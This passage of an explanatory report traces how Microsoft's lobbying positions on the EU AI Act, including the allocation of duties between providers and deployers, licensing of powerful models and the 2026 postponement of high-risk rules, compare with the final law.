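| Use | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public places | Prohibited, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Police searches of recorded footage | High-risk; police generally need authorisation, and untargeted searches are not allowed |
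| Live identification by shops or stadiums | High-risk; not prohibited by the Act, but subject to the GDPR |
| Verification, such as unlocking a phone | Outside the high-risk category for biometrics |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | Prohibited |
| Emotion recognition | Prohibited at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk |

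Like Microsoft's December 2018 proposal, the Act's rule for live police use of facial recognition requires outside approval except in emergencies. The Act is stricter because a court can only approve uses on its list of permitted purposes. Two of those purposes match Smith's 2018 examples of a missing child and a terrorist, but police forces wanted the same exceptions, and there is no evidence that Microsoft was responsible for them.

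The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, which, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre, also reopened the GDPR and other digital laws.

### Microsoft's limits on its own products

In 2022, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Microsoft restricted its facial recognition software to customers and partners it managed directly, and to uses it had approved in advance, Biometric Update reported. It also began to withdraw features designed to infer emotions from faces. This went further than the Commission's draft, which mostly required deployers to tell people that such a system was in use. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) judged the draft's provisions on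 emotion recognition insufficient.

A May 2023 Microsoft report shows how the company applied its internal review of sensitive uses. A California police department had wanted real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras. Microsoft refused and called the use "premature", according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. That wording left open the possibility that Microsoft would agree later.

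In May 2024 Microsoft changed the code of conduct for its Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Facial-Recognition Ban Points to Growing Qualms Over Privacy* reported that the new wording prohibited facial recognition by or for US law enforcement agencies. The change closed a possible way around the 2020 pledge, because a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images might perform some of the same tasks as a dedicated facial recognition product. Congress had still not passed the national law that Smith had made a condition of selling to US police.

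## How did Microsoft's later advocacy on the AI Act compare?

After 2020, Microsoft kept asking the EU to place each duty on whoever could best meet it, and turned that principle into specific requests about the AI Act. Its position changed most in 2023, when it called for new laws on the most powerful AI models that would apply regardless of how customers used them. It has said very little in public about the EU's 2026 decision to postpone the high-risk rules.

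### 2021: a restaurant with one service and two uses

In autumn 2021, Microsoft summarised its response to the Commission's draft AI Act. It supported the draft's "vision and direction" but thought many of the requirements were too prescriptive, and it used a restaurant to illustrate its main objection.

The restaurant might use a text-analysis service to scan customer reviews for positive feedback, which carries little risk. If it used the same service to search CVs for keywords and draw up a shortlist for a job, applicants could lose a chance of work because of the software.

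The draft dealt badly with such cases because it followed the EU's model for product safety, known as the New Legislative Framework. Under that model, a toy manufacturer decides what the toy is for, checks that it is safe for that purpose and then sells it. The draft similarly required the developer of a high-risk AI system to state its intended purpose, assess it for that purpose and monitor it after the sale. The deployer mainly had to follow the instructions and report problems.

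A text-analysis service has no single purpose to assess. A developer who tests it on reviews learns little about how it would perform in hiring. Testing it for every high-risk use a customer might think of would be expensive and could still miss the fault that matters. Suppose a restaurant uses it to search job applications for "continuous employment". The software may find the phrase without error and still lower the ranking of applicants who took time off to raise children. The restaurant caused that by choosing the phrase, and the developer would probably never hear of it.

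The draft also left unclear whether a customer who put a harmless system to a high-risk use would take over the developer's duties. It did transfer those duties to a customer who changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk.

Microsoft wanted the AI Act to add a "deployer" role and to hold "those closest to the potentially impacted citizens" accountable, especially in the high-risk uses listed in the draft. It reasoned that AI suppliers "frequently have no visibility" of how customers build the suppliers' services into their own systems. It accepted that suppliers should still test their systems, be open about them and have governance procedures.

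Microsoft also asked for a reference to technology suppliers to be moved from Recital 60 into the main text. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, and this one encouraged suppliers of software and pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that had to comply. Microsoft was therefore asking for binding duties on suppliers, though probably much lighter ones than the draft gave developers.

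Microsoft also wanted requirements based on outcomes and processes. The draft, for example, required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which few large data sets are. An outcome requirement might limit how much more often a system wrongly rejects women than men. A process requirement might require the developer to look for such differences and record what it did about them. Either would give companies more freedom, but a company can follow a process faithfully and still release a harmful product. The final Act kept the rule on data but required companies to meet it only "to the best extent possible".

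Microsoft again wanted whoever was closest to the system's use to be responsible for monitoring it after sale. That makes sense for the restaurant, where only the manager can compare the rejected applicants with the people hired. But if forty customers run into the same fault, only the developer can notice the pattern and correct the software. The final Act requires the developer to run a monitoring system, and deployers to monitor their own use and report problems.

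Microsoft had changed its mind on one point since 2020. Klynge had asked for different rules for safety and for fundamental rights, but the company now praised the goal of a "single, uniform set of requirements" and thought it achievable. Microsoft did not explain the change, but it may have expected outcome-based requirements to be flexible enough for both kinds of harm.

### The restaurant under the final Act

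The final Act of 2024 replaced the draft's "user" with "deployer", the word Microsoft had asked for. The definition barely changed, but the duties that came with the new name mattered more. Deployers of high-risk systems must put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs and tell the people affected that the system is in use.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 6 exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people, as shortlisting software usually does. The division of duties then depends on how the restaurant came by its software:

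- If Microsoft sells a service for screening CVs, Microsoft is the provider and has the main duties. The restaurant is the deployer.
- If a recruitment company builds a screening product on Microsoft's text-analysis service, that company is the provider. Microsoft must give it the information and technical help it needs to comply, under a written agreement.
- If the restaurant itself turns a general text-analysis service to CVs, it takes on a provider's duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, describes this rule for deployers who "repurpose" someone else's system.

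In the last case, a small restaurant would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is more than Microsoft asked of deployers in its 2021 post. The original supplier must normally cooperate and provide the necessary information. Under the 2024 text, however, it is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A restaurant that ignored this restriction would have to meet all the requirements without any right to the supplier's help.

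### 2023: rules for models as well as uses

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) set out a five-point plan aimed mainly at the US government. It proposed different duties for three layers of the technology: the applications people use, the models underneath them, and the datacentres that run the models.

For applications, Smith mostly wanted governments to enforce existing law. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI. He wanted new laws, and preferably a new agency, for the other two layers. A company would need a licence to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. To get one, it would have to announce large training runs in advance, look for dangerous capabilities, let internal and external experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards.

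Licensed models would run only in licensed datacentres, whose operators would have to protect them from attack. Sensitive uses would also require checks on customers' identities, like those banks do to prevent money laundering.

Smith conceded that it would be hard to decide which models need a licence. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but it becomes a poor guide to what a model can do as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. Smith suggested starting with a computing threshold and soon replacing it with one based on a model's capabilities.

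Licensing a model differs from regulating only its uses, because a licence applies before anyone knows what customers will do with the model. A rule on recruitment software can protect job applicants, but it does not stop a company from releasing a model that could help someone attack a power grid, since nobody sells the model for that purpose. Applicants would still need that rule if models were licensed, because a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still produce an unfair shortlist. Smith also noted that developers had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only after releasing it to some users.

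Microsoft could have borne the cost of licensing more easily than most companies. It had built OpenAI a supercomputer with more than 10,000 graphics processors, and nearly 350 of its staff worked on responsible AI. Smith tried to address this advantage by limiting the regime to a small number of models and allowing developers to build and license their own datacentres. But a start-up close to the threshold would still have faced a fixed cost that was negligible for Microsoft.

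The European version was more cautious. At the end of June 2023 Smith, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, asked the EU to attach obligations to powerful models, but mentioned licences for them only as part of a voluntary code for the G7 group of large economies. Smith also "fully" supported the Act's requirement that developers of high-risk systems manage risks and monitor the systems after sale. In 2021 Microsoft had wanted that monitoring to take place closer to where the systems were used. Smith also made a new suggestion, that public authorities buying high-risk AI could demand third-party audits.

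The final Act regulates general-purpose AI models but does not require a licence to release them. Every provider of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The computing threshold resembles Smith's, but that does not show that Microsoft was responsible for it.

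### 2025: who answers for a customer's conduct?

Crampton, by then Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described the company's preparations in *Innovating in line with the European Union’s AI Act* in January 2025, shortly before the Act's prohibitions took effect. Microsoft had sent its engineering teams questions designed to find products that might violate the prohibitions. It had also changed its contracts to bar customers from using its generative AI services for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character.

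Crampton wrote of "shared responsibility", whereas the 2021 post had stressed accountability close to the people affected. She accepted that Microsoft must support customers who build its tools into high-risk systems, and pointed to the 33 notes it had published since 2019 on the capabilities and limits of its products. She also asked when a company that substantially fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a model provider itself. In guidelines that July, the Commission said that, as a rule of thumb, this happens when the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

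On the day of Crampton's post, Microsoft said it was asking the EU to clarify how far developers must prevent their customers from breaking the new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025). Fines can reach 7% of a company's global revenue. If a school used a general-purpose model to read pupils' emotions, which the Act prohibits, the school would be breaking the law, but it is less clear what the supplier should have done to stop it.

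The Commission issued guidance on the prohibitions in February. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the guidance describes a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. That makes the school the deployer, but it does not settle how many precautions the supplier must take.

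In the summer Microsoft had to decide whether to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which 13 independent experts had drawn up to show providers how to meet the new duties on models. The code was voluntary, but signatories would get "streamlined compliance", according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). On 18 July Smith told Reuters it was "likely" that Microsoft would sign, while Meta refused, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Microsoft had signed by the end of the month, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Microsoft could have refused, as Meta did, but signing added little to its obligations because the duties themselves became binding on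 2 August anyway.

### 2026: the EU postpones the high-risk rules

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dates the European Parliament's adoption of the AI part of the Digital Omnibus to June 2026, but Parliament's own research service dates it to 29 May. Member states gave their final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

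Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow official EU standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Crampton's post mentions that Microsoft helps write these standards.

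The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Model providers such as Microsoft are therefore already supervised, while a restaurant that uses AI to screen CVs has another year before the postponed duties apply to it. Until then, the applicants it rejects must rely on existing law.

Microsoft does not seem to have taken a public position on the delay. Microsoft (2026) welcomed the Digital Omnibus as "a constructive step" in a paper of 30 January, but the paper covered only data protection and online privacy. DIGITALEUROPE, by contrast, called the delay "a necessary pause" in its *AI omnibus* (2026) and wanted further simplification. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give more time.

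### The five suggestions and the AI Act

The Act divides duties mostly as Microsoft wanted. It does much less to take AI's benefits into account, which Microsoft had also requested but said little more about.

| Klynge's wording in 2020 | Microsoft's later position | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| "adopt governance standards and procedures for operationalizing trustworthy AI", by law if necessary | Process-based requirements (2021); compulsory risk management for high-risk systems and licences for the most capable models (2023) | Compulsory risk and quality management for providers of high-risk systems; voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
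| "Leave space for positive uses of AI" | A warning that prescriptive rules could hinder innovation (2021) | Exemptions in Article 6 for some Annex III uses without significant risk, but none for a system just because it is safer than the alternative |
| "Differentiate types of harm" | One uniform set of requirements (2021); extra rules for powerful models (2023) | Two routes to high-risk status in Article 6, through product safety or Annex III, with largely the same requirements; some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights |
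| "Clarify which requirements apply to which actors" | A deployer role and monitoring close to the use (2021); "shared responsibility" (2025) | Separate duties for providers and deployers; a deployer that turns a system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties |
| "Rely on existing laws and regulatory frameworks as much as possible" | Existing law for most applications, new law for highly capable models and datacentres (2023) | Existing law plus new rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models; no licences |

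### Did Microsoft try to move duties to its customers?

Microsoft made this request publicly, in Klynge's post, the restaurant example and Smith's European post of 2023. These texts don't support the charge that Microsoft praised regulation in public and asked for something else in private, although letters or minutes of meetings might.

Whether the request was fair depends largely on whether Microsoft could know how customers used its services. A business that sends text to an online service does not have to reveal whether the text is a review or a CV, and many customers would object if the supplier read it. But a supplier sets its own terms of sale. Since 2022 Microsoft had approved each use of its facial recognition software in advance, and in 2023 Smith proposed customer checks for sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft could not practically vet every restaurant, but it could ask customers to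 declare any high-risk use when they signed up, so its lack of visibility was partly its own choice.

Microsoft also supported duties that would apply to itself, including licensing for datacentres like its own, which counts against the idea that it only wanted to shed responsibility. But duties on powerful models do little to help the restaurant, which would still have to find out whether its shortlist was fair.

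The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Digital Omnibus with lobbying papers article by article in *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026). They concluded that the Commission had adopted key messages from Google, Microsoft, Meta and their associations. They put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Their evidence on Microsoft concerns data protection. The company's German branch had lobbied for a narrower definition of personal data, similar to the one the Commission proposed.

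Similar wording shows that a company got what it wanted but doesn't prove that the company caused the change. The groups themselves think insurers were mainly responsible for the proposal to loosen the rules on automated decisions. In its January paper, Microsoft saw "limited benefits" in that change but welcomed the provisions that make it easier to train AI on personal data.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, all the big technology companies belong to DIGITALEUROPE. Microsoft could therefore benefit from the association's campaign for a delay without having to defend it, but its membership does not prove that it wanted a delay.
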